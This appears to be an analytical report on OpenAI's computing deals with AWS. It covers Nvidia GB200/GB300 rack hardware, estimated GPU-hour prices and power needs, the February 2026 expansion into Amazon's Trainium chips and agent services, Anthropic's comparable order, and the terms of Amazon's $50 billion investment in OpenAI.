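| Total NVLink speed | 130 terabytes a second | 130 terabytes a second |
| Outside network connection per GPU | 400 gigabits a second | up to 800 gigabits a second |

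(A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for the GB200, but these assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.)

AWS put its GB200 machines on general sale in July 2025. The GB300 version followed on December 2, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). OpenAI was already using machines on November 3, so those were probably GB200s, unless AWS gave it early access to the GB300s.

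### The UltraServer and the cluster

AWS rents out computing as instances, virtual computers that a customer can start and stop. An UltraServer is a group of instances with a dedicated fast connection between their AI chips, as AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* explains. Each GB200 instance has four GPUs, the same number as one tray, and 18 instances make up the full 72-GPU UltraServer. AWS also sells a half-size version with 36 GPUs.

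Nvidia designed most of what is inside the rack. AWS adds its own networking and the Nitro System, hardware and software that handle storage and data traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, Nitro also prevents AWS's own staff from reading customers' data. OpenAI has reason to want that protection because it is putting its models on machines owned by an investor in Anthropic.

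NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack. Between racks, data travels over AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network, which gives each GPU in a GB200 UltraServer 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, one-eighteenth of NVLink's speed in one direction. Nvidia's GB300 design has an 800-gigabit connection, which raises that to one-ninth. EFA reduces delay by letting GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the operating system, and it spreads traffic over several paths to get around congestion and failures.

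AWS groups UltraServers into UltraClusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs. OpenAI described its GPUs as "on the same network," but an order for hundreds of thousands would fill several UltraClusters. Brown, the AWS vice president, wrote in an AWS post that the latest UltraCluster network could span the company's largest data centers. Even so, OpenAI may not be able to use all its AWS chips for a single training run, and neither company has said it can.

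### Splitting one model across many GPUs

A finished model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, so holding it requires at least six GB200 GPUs. Training it takes far more memory because the chips must also store how each weight should change and a record of earlier changes. A common method uses 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for this model. That is more than a GB200 rack can hold, but it would fit in a GB300 rack with some room left for intermediate results.

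The developer therefore divides the model. Different groups of GPUs hold different layers, the successive stages of calculation in the model, and the GPUs in a group divide the work of each layer. One training step then goes as follows:

1. A batch of text enters the first layer. Each GPU in the group calculates its part, and the group combines the parts before the next layer can start.
2. After the last layer, the chips compare the model's predictions with the real text.
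3. They work backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, again exchanging partial results along the way.
4. Other racks have done the same with different text and their own copies of the model. All the racks average their changes, update the weights and begin the next step.

The GPUs exchange data hundreds of times in the first and third stages, and often have to wait for it. The averaging in the last stage happens once per step, and the chips can do some of it while they are still calculating. Sending 10 gigabytes takes about 11 milliseconds at full NVLink speed and 200 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit network connection, so engineers try to keep the frequent exchanges on NVLink and use the slower network for the averaging. AWS's *Train and deploy AI models at trillion-parameter scale with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* presents SageMaker HyperPod, which manages large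 training jobs and can keep related work within one UltraServer.

One slow or broken GPU can hold up thousands because all the racks wait for one another. HyperPod replaces a faulty instance with a spare from the same rack, but AWS or the customer has to keep some working chips idle for this.

In inference, the model cannot start on the next token until it has finished the previous one, so small delays add up. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and two exchanges between GPUs per layer, every token involves 200 waits. If each wait lasts five microseconds, waiting adds one second to a 1,000-token answer, and if each lasts 50 microseconds, it adds ten. Shortening these waits requires a faster connection rather than faster GPUs.

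Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialized parts. Those parts can sit on different GPUs, so tokens constantly move between chips. This makes it especially useful to connect many GPUs with NVLink. AWS's older servers link only eight GPUs this way, so models that need more than eight have to use the slower network between servers.

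Nvidia projects that a GB200 rack runs trillion-parameter models 30 times as fast as the older H100 but trains them only four times as fast. The 30-fold figure applies to long requests with a strict limit on response time, which suit a large NVLink system. It also includes gains from using four-bit numbers. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to see the same improvement in all its work.

An operator can also have one group of GPUs process the request and another generate the answer. The intermediate results must then move between the groups, often over the slower network. In March 2026, AWS added support for Nvidia software that speeds up this transfer, and wrote that communication between chips can become a bottleneck as models grow (AWS, 2026).

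### Why agents need CPUs

CPUs carry out the commands that an agent's model writes, such as opening a web page. GPUs are poorly suited to this because they are fastest at repeating the same calculation on many numbers at once, while a web browser runs a long series of different small steps. An agent usually needs its own virtual computer, so that its mistakes cannot damage another user's files. That computer stays reserved while the model generates its next command, so running more agents takes more CPUs. Training adds to the need when a developer has a model attempt many tasks and runs programs to check the results.

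The Grace CPUs in the racks cannot take on all of this because they also have to supply the GPUs with data, but they help explain the "tens of millions of CPUs" in the November statement. Each Grace chip has 72 cores, the parts that run programs, and AWS counts each core as one virtual CPU. An order of 300,000 GPUs would include about 10.8 million virtual CPUs, and OpenAI could reach 20 million by adding around 130,000 more 72-core processors.

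The companies were almost certainly counting virtual CPUs rather than physical processors. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI* rates the Grace CPU at 300 watts, so 20 million physical ones would need six gigawatts, about three times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. At four virtual CPUs per agent, 20 million could run five million agents at once.

### The price of a GPU-hour

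If the average of $5.4 billion a year pays for 300,000 GPUs, OpenAI spends about $18,100 a year on each. That is $2.07 for each of the 8,760 hours in a year, whether or not OpenAI uses the chip. The figure of 300,000 GPUs is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed GPUs | Cost per GPU per year | Cost per GPU per hour | Racks | Power at 130 kilowatts per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
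| 200,000 | $27,100 | $3.10 | 2,780 | 0.36 gigawatts |
| 300,000 | $18,100 | $2.07 | 4,170 | 0.54 gigawatts |
| 400,000 | $13,600 | $1.55 | 5,560 | 0.72 gigawatts |

Even the number of GPUs is unclear. The companies wrote "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in one part of the statement and "hundreds of thousands of chips" in another. If the total were 300,000 chips including the Grace CPUs, only 200,000 would be GPUs, each costing $3.10 an hour. A Blackwell GPU is also made of two pieces of silicon joined together (TechRadar, 2024). If the 300,000 instead counted each piece separately, there would be 150,000 complete GPUs, each costing $4.13 an hour.

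The timing of delivery can also raise the price. If AWS installs 300,000 GPUs evenly until the end of 2026 and the whole contract ends in November 2032, OpenAI has each GPU for an average of about 6.4 years, and the price rises from $2.07 to $2.25 an hour. If each batch of machines has its own seven-year term, the price stays at $2.07. The hourly rate may also fall as the chips age. A rate that fell steadily from $3 to $1 would average about $2.

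Some of the money probably pays for things other than GPUs. In large contracts, AI developers often choose the storage, networking and CPUs as well as the GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If these extras took up 15% of the $38 billion, each GPU would cost $1.76 an hour. Any credits or rebates from AWS would reduce OpenAI's real cost further.

### Comparison with other rental prices

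In the summer of 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the same kind of machine, a 72-GPU GB200 UltraServer, at about $762 an hour, or $10.58 per GPU. Renting 300,000 GPUs at that rate for seven years would cost about $195 billion, and $38 billion would pay for only about 59,000. OpenAI must therefore have a much lower price, even if its order is near the bottom of the "hundreds of thousands" range.

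The published price is for short reservations, typically a day to several weeks. AWS has to charge enough to cover the time when no one has booked the machine, a risk that a seven-year customer removes. Other suppliers also charge less for longer commitments. In November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median hourly price of Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, was $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved. Neither figure includes the privately negotiated contracts that the largest customers use.

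A closer comparison is Microsoft's five-year contract with the data center company IREN. Microsoft agreed to pay about $9.7 billion for 200 megawatts of GB300 machines, which IREN planned to install in stages through 2026. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, so Microsoft would get about 96,000 GPUs for $1.94 billion a year, or $2.31 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, OpenAI's $5.4 billion a year would pay for about 270,000 GPUs. This supports the assumption of 300,000, though OpenAI might have obtained a better price because its order was larger and its contract longer.

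OpenAI also signed when prices were low. In June 2025, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced price cuts of up to 45% for its H100 servers. By that October, one-year H100 contracts had fallen to $1.70 per GPU-hour, the lowest price in SemiAnalysis' account. At $2.07 per hour, a Blackwell GPU cost only about a fifth more than an H100, for more than twice the calculating speed.

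Prices then rose, and one-year H100 contracts reached $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to enter service before August or September. AWS raised its own reservation prices twice that year. The first increase raised the price of a server with eight H200s, an improved version of the H100, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The second took effect on July 1 and raised it to $47.76, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026).

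IREN's prices rose even faster. By the time it had delivered the first quarter of Microsoft's order, its newest three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million a year per megawatt, according to The Energy Mag. Microsoft was paying about $9.7 million. With the same conversion from megawatts to GPUs, the new contracts cost at least $4.76 per GPU-hour. Their shorter term explains part of the difference, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

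If the contract fixed the price in November 2025, OpenAI had a bargain a year later, and AWS could have earned more by waiting. The later years carry more risk for OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis, most large rentals by AI developers last four or five years, most commonly five. OpenAI will be paying for GB200s and GB300s for at least two years longer than that. ServeTheHome's *AWS and OpenAI Ink $38B NVIDIA Deal* pointed out that Nvidia's next generation of racks was due in late 2026, just as AWS finished installing this one. By 2032 the chips will be several generations old, and they will be worth their price only if computing is still scarce or the rate OpenAI pays falls as they age.

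### How much power the machines need

At 72 GPUs per rack, 300,000 GPUs fill about 4,170 racks. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, together they need about 0.54 gigawatts before cooling. That would add more than a quarter to the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With typical overheads for cooling and other equipment, the total rises to about 0.7 gigawatts.

The 130-kilowatt figure is a compromise between published ratings. Nvidia's hardware guide lists about 120 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, while the server maker Supermicro lists 125 to 135. Lenovo rates its GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Nvidia's design for groups of eight GB200 racks calls for 1.2 megawatts per group, or 150 kilowatts per rack. Using 120 to 150 kilowatts per rack gives an estimate of 0.50 to 0.63 gigawatts for 300,000 GPUs. A larger share of GB300s would push the estimate toward the upper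 end.

AWS must have enough power available to meet these ratings, but the racks will often use less. Their consumption rises and falls with the work. Nvidia measured these swings in a GB200 rack and found that the original power supplies passed them on to the electricity grid. It added energy storage to the GB300's power supplies to smooth out the swings.

The power estimate can also be used to check the number of chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt refers to the power of the servers alone, owning and running 300,000 GPUs would cost AWS about $4.6 billion a year, leaving a modest profit from the $5.4 billion a year OpenAI pays. With 400,000 GPUs, the cost would be about $6.1 billion and AWS would lose money. If the equipment lasted seven years, Epoch's estimate would fall to about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, and AWS could still profit on 400,000. An order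 well above that would be hard to explain at this price, unless AWS buys its chips for much less than Epoch assumes.

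## The February 2026 expansion and Amazon's own chips

Less than four months after the November agreement, OpenAI and AWS added $100 billion to it. Amazon announced several arrangements at once on February 27, 2026:

- OpenAI will spend the additional $100 billion with AWS over eight years.
- As part of that, it will use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
- The two companies will build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for AI agents and offer it on Bedrock.
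- AWS will be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents.
- OpenAI and Amazon will develop custom models for Amazon's own products.

Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

### How the two sums combine

The old and new commitments add up to $138 billion, which Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, rounded to "almost $140 billion." The original seven-year commitment ends in November 2032 and the new eight-year one in February 2034, though the companies may have moved the original $38 billion onto the new term. In its version of the announcement, OpenAI called the existing contract a "multi-year agreement" and did not repeat the seven-year length.

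OpenAI's average bill depends on which reading is correct and on when the Trainium spending starts.

| Assumption | Average yearly payment |
|---|---|
| Two separate terms, each spread evenly | $17.9 billion until November 2032, then $12.5 billion |
| All $138 billion on one eight-year term | $17.3 billion |
| Two separate terms, with no Trainium spending before 2027 | $5.4 billion in 2026, $19.4 billion until November 2032, then $14.0 billion |

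The last row is probably the closest. Amazon told investors in its results for the first quarter of 2026 that OpenAI's use of Trainium "begins ramping in 2027," so payments would rise gradually rather than jump at the start of that year. If the eight years begin only when the first machines are ready, the contract would run into 2035.

The companies did not disclose yearly minimums for the expansion, or whether OpenAI could spend some of the $100 billion on Nvidia machines if Trainium performed poorly. They wrote that the expansion "includes" the two gigawatts, so the money may also pay for storage, CPUs and other services. The total may have changed since then, because in October 2026 Amazon listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements, without giving a value.

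Two gigawatts is slightly more than the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Dividing $100 billion by two gigawatts and eight years gives $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year. If the November agreement covers 300,000 GPUs, it costs about $10 billion a year per gigawatt of server power, or $7.8 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Trainium therefore looks cheaper, but the delivery schedule could remove much of the difference. If AWS installed the two gigawatts evenly through 2027 and 2028 and the contract ended in February 2034, OpenAI would pay about $8.1 billion for each gigawatt-year it could use. The companies did not specify whether the two gigawatts refer to server power or total site power.

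### The stateful runtime and Frontier

Most developers reach AI models through a stateless API. As *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains, the model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the developer has to resend all the context with each new one. This works well for a single question but becomes awkward for an agent that runs for days.

An agent that handles refunds for a shop might read the order, ask the customer for a photograph, wait for the parcel to come back and then issue the payment. With a stateless API, the shop's own software has to record every step, log the agent in to each system and restart it in the right place after a failure. A stateful runtime takes over this work. It stores the agent's history, controls which systems the agent can access and gives it a computer to work on. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock*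 (2026) argued that agents already reason well and that running them reliably across real systems is the harder problem. The model still has to read the relevant history at each step, which mattered to Microsoft because its exclusive rights covered stateless APIs.

The companies expected to launch the runtime within "the next few months." On April 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview of Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, the companies developed the service jointly. It combines OpenAI's models with AgentCore, AWS's set of tools for running agents, and the harness from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. (A harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands.) Managed Agents closely matches the description of the February runtime, so it is almost certainly the same project under a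 new name. According to OpenAI (2026), it was still in public preview on December 1, nine months after the February announcement.

Frontier is broader and lets a company manage teams of agents that share information and follow common rules on security and access. AWS has exclusive rights only to "third-party" distribution, so Google and Oracle cannot sell Frontier, but OpenAI can still sell it directly. Customers who buy it through Amazon use it on Bedrock, while those who buy it from OpenAI use it on Azure. The companies did not announce how they would divide the revenue from Amazon's sales.

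The custom models are the least defined part of the deal. Amazon's teams will be able to adapt OpenAI's models for customer-facing products, including the voice assistant Alexa, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon presented OpenAI's models as an addition to its own Nova models. It did not disclose what it would pay for the custom models or how much of Alexa would use them.

### How Trainium differs from a GPU

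Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, makes Trainium chips only for AI. Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics chips, and Nvidia has added parts for AI with each generation. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces much of the difference between the two designs to this history.

A model's calculations consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Any AI chip has to cut these tables into small blocks, called tiles, that fit in its fast on-chip memory. It fetches two tiles, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total and fetches the next pair. A GPU organizes its work around thousands of threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side, and uses specialized units to multiply and move the tiles, while Trainium's basic unit of work is the tile. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Trainium3 could use the full speed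 of its main memory even when it fetched data in small pieces, but Nvidia's GPUs could not.

On paper, one Trainium3 chip reaches about 2.5 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, roughly half the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. Amazon compensates by connecting more chips. A Trainium3 UltraServer has 144 of them and a combined speed of about 360 petaflops, the same as an Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 GPUs.

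### Four-bit numbers and Trainium4

That comparison does not hold for four-bit floating-point (FP4) numbers. A GB300 rack is three times as fast with these as with eight-bit numbers. Amazon and OpenAI promised "significantly higher FP4 compute performance" from Trainium4, which suggests they saw room for improvement.

Four bits allow only 16 combinations. A common version of FP4 can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Most of a model's weights are much smaller than the nonzero values, so the software divides each small block of weights by a shared scaling factor and rounds the results. With a factor of 0.05, for example, the weights 0.11, −0.26 and 0.047 become 2.2, −5.2 and 0.94, which the chip stores as 2, −6 and 1. When it multiplies these by 0.05, it gets 0.10, −0.30 and 0.05.

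Rounding makes each weight slightly wrong, but many of the errors cancel out across the thousands of weights in a calculation. It also shrinks a model with a trillion weights from a terabyte to about half a terabyte, so the chip can read the weights nearly twice as fast for each token. A chip with suitable circuits also calculates faster. Rounding causes more problems in training, which depends on making very small changes to the weights.

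Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027 and expects it to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, five times the memory speed and twice the memory capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). Work limited by memory speed, including much of inference, would therefore run closer to five times faster than ten. These figures are targets, though Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reported that Trainium4 had already exceeded Amazon's earlier performance goals.

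OpenAI's commitment covers both Trainium3 and Trainium4, but the companies have not disclosed how much of each. If deliveries begin early in 2027, the first machines will have to be Trainium3s. OpenAI would benefit from taking more of its two gigawatts later if Trainium4 does more work per watt and arrives on time. In December 2026, Amazon also introduced the Trainium3SR, a system that adds a second chip with very fast built-in memory to generate answers faster. According to Dotson, it raised the peak speed of Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, from 400 tokens a second to as many as 2,200. Neither company has said whether OpenAI will use the Trainium3SR.

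### Why Amazon says it costs less

In Amazon's letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 did about 30% more work per dollar than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 improved on Trainium2 by another 30% to 40%. These figures imply that Trainium3 does 1.7 to 1.8 times as much work per dollar as the GPUs that competed with Trainium2. They do not show the same lead over Nvidia's newer chips, which have also improved.

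Trainium costs less mainly because Amazon does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on a chip it designs itself. Jassy expected Trainium eventually to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars in capital expenditure each year. He also expected Amazon's operating margin to be several percentage points higher than if it used other companies' chips for inference. Amazon would therefore keep part of the savings and pass the rest to customers through lower prices.

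Outside evidence came only in November 2026, when SemiAnalysis published Trainium3's first results on AgentX, a test that replays real sessions with programming agents. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the test's first dataset came from 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request contained about 142,000 tokens, because agents resend so much of their earlier work, and the median answer contained only 444.

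Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other chip in the test except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin, at all the response speeds they compared. Its main weakness was the wait before the first token of an answer. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. The test used an openly available model with 744 billion weights, running in FP4.

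Most of this advantage seems to come from price. EconoTimes gives a cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip, presumably per hour. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 chip at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company, or 2.2 times as much. Multiplying 2.2 by 1.04, to account for Trainium3's 4% performance lead, gives 2.29, almost exactly the reported maximum. If SemiAnalysis calculated it this way, the two chips did about the same amount of work, and Amazon's cost less than half as much. Matching a chip with a much higher peak speed is still an achievement, and it supports the view of Chen and colleagues that Trainium's design matters as well as its low cost.

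These results are not fully independent, because Amazon submitted them itself and its engineers helped SemiAnalysis check the firm's separate tests of the chip's design. AgentX measures only inference, and OpenAI's own models may behave differently from the one tested. The dollar figures are the owner's costs, not the rent OpenAI pays, so AWS could own a chip that costs half as much as Nvidia's and charge OpenAI only a little less for it.

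### Moving a model from Nvidia to Trainium

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming toolkit. When a PyTorch program multiplies two tables of numbers, it calls a kernel, a small program that performs the operation on a particular kind of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, these kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which engineers have been improving for nearly two decades. CUDA does not run on Trainium, so AWS has to supply equivalent kernels in its own system, Neuron.

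Until recently the move also meant rewriting the program around the kernels. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes the old method, which recorded a series of operations and translated them all together before running them. PyTorch users were used to running each operation immediately, which makes mistakes easier to find. The old method also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among many chips, so researchers had to learn a new way to write training programs.

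AWS's newer software runs PyTorch directly. In principle, a developer can replace "cuda" with "neuron" where the program selects its chip and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Chen and Patel liked the software after using it for a couple of weeks, but they ran into bugs and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem."

Large developers like OpenAI write their own kernels for the operations that take the most time, and engineers must rewrite those for Trainium's tiles. They also need to divide each model among 144 slower chips instead of 72 faster ones, then check that its answers are still as good with different rounding. It is easier to start with inference because a finished model changes little. Researchers developing a new model constantly try different designs, and each one may need an operation that nobody has yet written for Trainium.

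OpenAI has some time for this work before its Trainium use grows in 2027. It was also working with AWS on training by September 2026. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*, that AWS had "partnered with OpenAI on model training," but did not say whether that work involved Trainium.

### Anthropic's larger order

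Anthropic has already shown that a leading AI developer can depend on Trainium. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Amazon said it had launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's Claude models. By April 20, 2026, Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train Claude and respond to users (Anthropic, 2026). It signed a much larger agreement with Amazon that day, less than two months after OpenAI's.

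| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 27, 2026 | April 20, 2026 |
| Spending on AWS | $100 billion over eight years, on top of the earlier $38 billion | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| New capacity | About two gigawatts | Up to five gigawatts |
| Chips | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Trainium2 through Trainium4 |
| Timing | Use begins to grow in 2027 | Nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026 |

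*Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has an option to buy later generations and that its commitment includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose CPU. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time and may add up to $20 billion.

Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because "more than $100 billion" is a minimum and "up to" five gigawatts is a maximum. Five gigawatts for $100 billion over ten years would cost $2 billion per gigawatt per year, less than a third of OpenAI's simple average. Amazon would be unlikely to sell at that price, so Anthropic would probably pay much more than $100 billion if it used all the capacity.

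OpenAI and its rival Anthropic will draw on the same supply of chips. Their orders total up to seven gigawatts, nearly twice the 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity that AWS added in 2025. Jassy wrote in spring 2026 that customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and a significant part of Trainium4. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whose order Amazon must fill first if it runs short of chips.

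### Why a second large customer matters

Designing a chip and writing its software cost about the same whether Amazon makes a hundred thousand chips or several million. More customers spread that cost over more chips and find more of the software's faults. A second large buyer also protects Amazon if Anthropic moves some of its work to another supplier. In October 2025, Jassy described Rainier as "specific for Anthropic" and said he hoped other customers would build large clusters with Trainium3, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

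OpenAI was the kind of customer Amazon wanted for its Trainium chips. By July, Amazon (2026) was presenting Trainium as the choice of "the two leading AI labs in the world," ahead of a list of smaller users such as Uber and Pinterest. Amazon plans to start selling the chips to companies outside AWS in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The endorsement will be useful then, because those buyers will have to run the machines themselves and so have more reason to want proof that the chips and software work.

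Greater demand for Amazon's chips from OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the two companies' ability to pay, so the analyst firm Constellation Research went too far when it concluded that together they "guarantee" it. OpenAI's choice of Trainium is also weaker evidence of quality than its choice of AWS in November, when Amazon owned no part of OpenAI. Amazon announced the Trainium order together with its investment in the company.

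### More than a rental contract

ABI Research, another analyst firm, saw the February deal as significantly strengthening a relationship that had mainly concerned hosting OpenAI's models. That leaves out the November agreement, under which OpenAI was already renting machines worth far more than any hosting business the two companies had at the time. But the companies' roles did change in February. As well as renting machines to OpenAI, AWS would now develop chips for it to use, distribute its software and help it build a new product, while Amazon was to invest in OpenAI and use its models.

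These roles reinforce one another. OpenAI and Amazon said the Trainium capacity would support the runtime and Frontier, so if AWS sells more of OpenAI's agents, OpenAI needs more of AWS's machines. An ordinary tenant's landlord has no such part in finding the tenant's customers. The engineering is closer too, since OpenAI must adapt its models to Amazon's chips and cannot easily take that work to another cloud. (Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside AWS may eventually loosen this tie.)

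The only firm sum in the commercial terms, however, is for computing. OpenAI and Amazon gave no sales targets for Frontier or the runtime and no value for the custom models. Amazon also did not rely only on OpenAI for agents. On December 2, 2026, it announced that customers could build agents with Anthropic's Claude through a similar managed service on Bedrock (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026).

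The February deal created a new kind of relationship between OpenAI and Amazon, in which Amazon was an investor, cloud provider, distributor and user of OpenAI's models. Microsoft had long combined the same roles, and Amazon had a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Amazon's position was weaker than Microsoft's in one important respect. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, whereas Amazon announced only that it could adapt certain models for its own applications.

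## Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI

Amazon agreed to buy $50 billion of OpenAI's shares in two parts. The first $15 billion was due on March 31, 2026, as part of a larger funding round. A separate contract, called an equity commitment letter, covered the other $35 billion. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), its report to US regulators on February 27, includes the letter with some terms blacked out.

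### When Amazon had to pay

Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it liked. Either of two events would force it to buy everything that was left:

- If OpenAI reached certain undisclosed milestones, Amazon had to pay five business days after OpenAI notified it.
- If OpenAI planned to list its shares in the United States, Amazon had to pay four weeks after OpenAI notified it, or five business days after OpenAI made its registration papers public, whichever came later.

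If neither event happened and Amazon chose not to pay, the commitment would expire on December 31, 2028.

The letter also fixed the price. Amazon would get 21,812,252 shares for the first $15 billion and 50,895,254 for the rest, or about $687.69 a share in both cases. If OpenAI's shares doubled in value, Amazon could still buy at the old price. If they halved and neither event occurred, it could let the commitment expire. Its main risk was a listing at a low price, which could force it to pay $35 billion for shares worth half as much. (Amazon had some protection, because its unbought shares would get any improvement in conversion terms that OpenAI owed existing holders after a cheap share sale.)

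Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was in bankruptcy proceedings or had agreed to sell itself, or if the purchase lacked a required regulatory approval. If OpenAI met the conditions, it could ask a court to make Amazon pay. Amazon was buying through a subsidiary and guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations.

### The redacted terms

Amazon removed the definition of the milestones from the public copy. It also removed the definitions of a "material breach," the regulatory approvals it needed, and a "specified event" that could delay or end its obligation. Two more conditions are missing under the heading "Commercial Agreements." Amazon's duty to invest therefore depended partly on the companies' business dealings, in ways outsiders cannot see.

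One publicly known link between the investment and the business deal is that the $35 billion commitment would end if either company validly terminated their joint collaboration agreement, the contract for offering services based on OpenAI's models to Amazon and on AWS. That contract is also secret, so outsiders do not know how either side could end it, as GeekWire pointed out. Termination would not undo Amazon's earlier share purchases.

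The collaboration agreement is separate from the computing contract. OpenAI could therefore have lost the $35 billion while still owing AWS for $138 billion of services, unless the redacted conditions or the computing contract prevented this. Amazon disclosed in its first-quarter report that the February expansion also included contractual obligations for Amazon on the performance of AWS's chips, but gave no details.

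Press reports linked the milestones to OpenAI's technology. The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible condition, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) referred to a "technological milestone." Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the trigger. But Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, so his remark does not rule out a payment that depends on reaching it.

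### What released the last $35 billion

Amazon paid the full amount within about five months of signing. *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界, gives the amounts from Amazon's July 31 quarterly report. The share numbers for the last two payments are calculated from the fixed price.

| Period | Payment | Shares | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million | $15.0 billion |
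| April to June 2026 | $13.7 billion | 19.9 million | $28.7 billion |
| July 2026 | $21.3 billion | 31.0 million | $50.0 billion |

Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment, sending the final $35B* (2026) said that Amazon had not disclosed which milestones released the money. This assumes that OpenAI had reached a milestone, but Amazon almost certainly paid by choice.

The listing clause could not have forced Amazon to pay by July. OpenAI had filed for its share sale confidentially in June, and the clause required a public filing. The milestone clause is also a poor fit, because it required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, and Amazon bought them in two parts. (The letter did allow a partial purchase if the law did not yet permit the whole.)

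According to 张's summary on a Chinese news site, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the *Financial Times* reported on August 1 that neither event had happened. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their cloud contract in April. That order makes sense because Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal, and the $35 billion commitment depended on the collaboration agreement remaining in effect.

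Amazon has not explained why it then paid so quickly. A listing in the first half of 2027 would have forced it to pay anyway, but waiting a year would have been worth about $1.4 billion at 4% interest. Amazon may have accepted that cost to strengthen a customer that had promised to spend far more at AWS.

### The size of Amazon's stake

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the round, including Amazon's full commitment, at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon's $50 billion is 5.9% of that valuation, but 张 put its stake at about 5%, as did Lee (2026) in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*.

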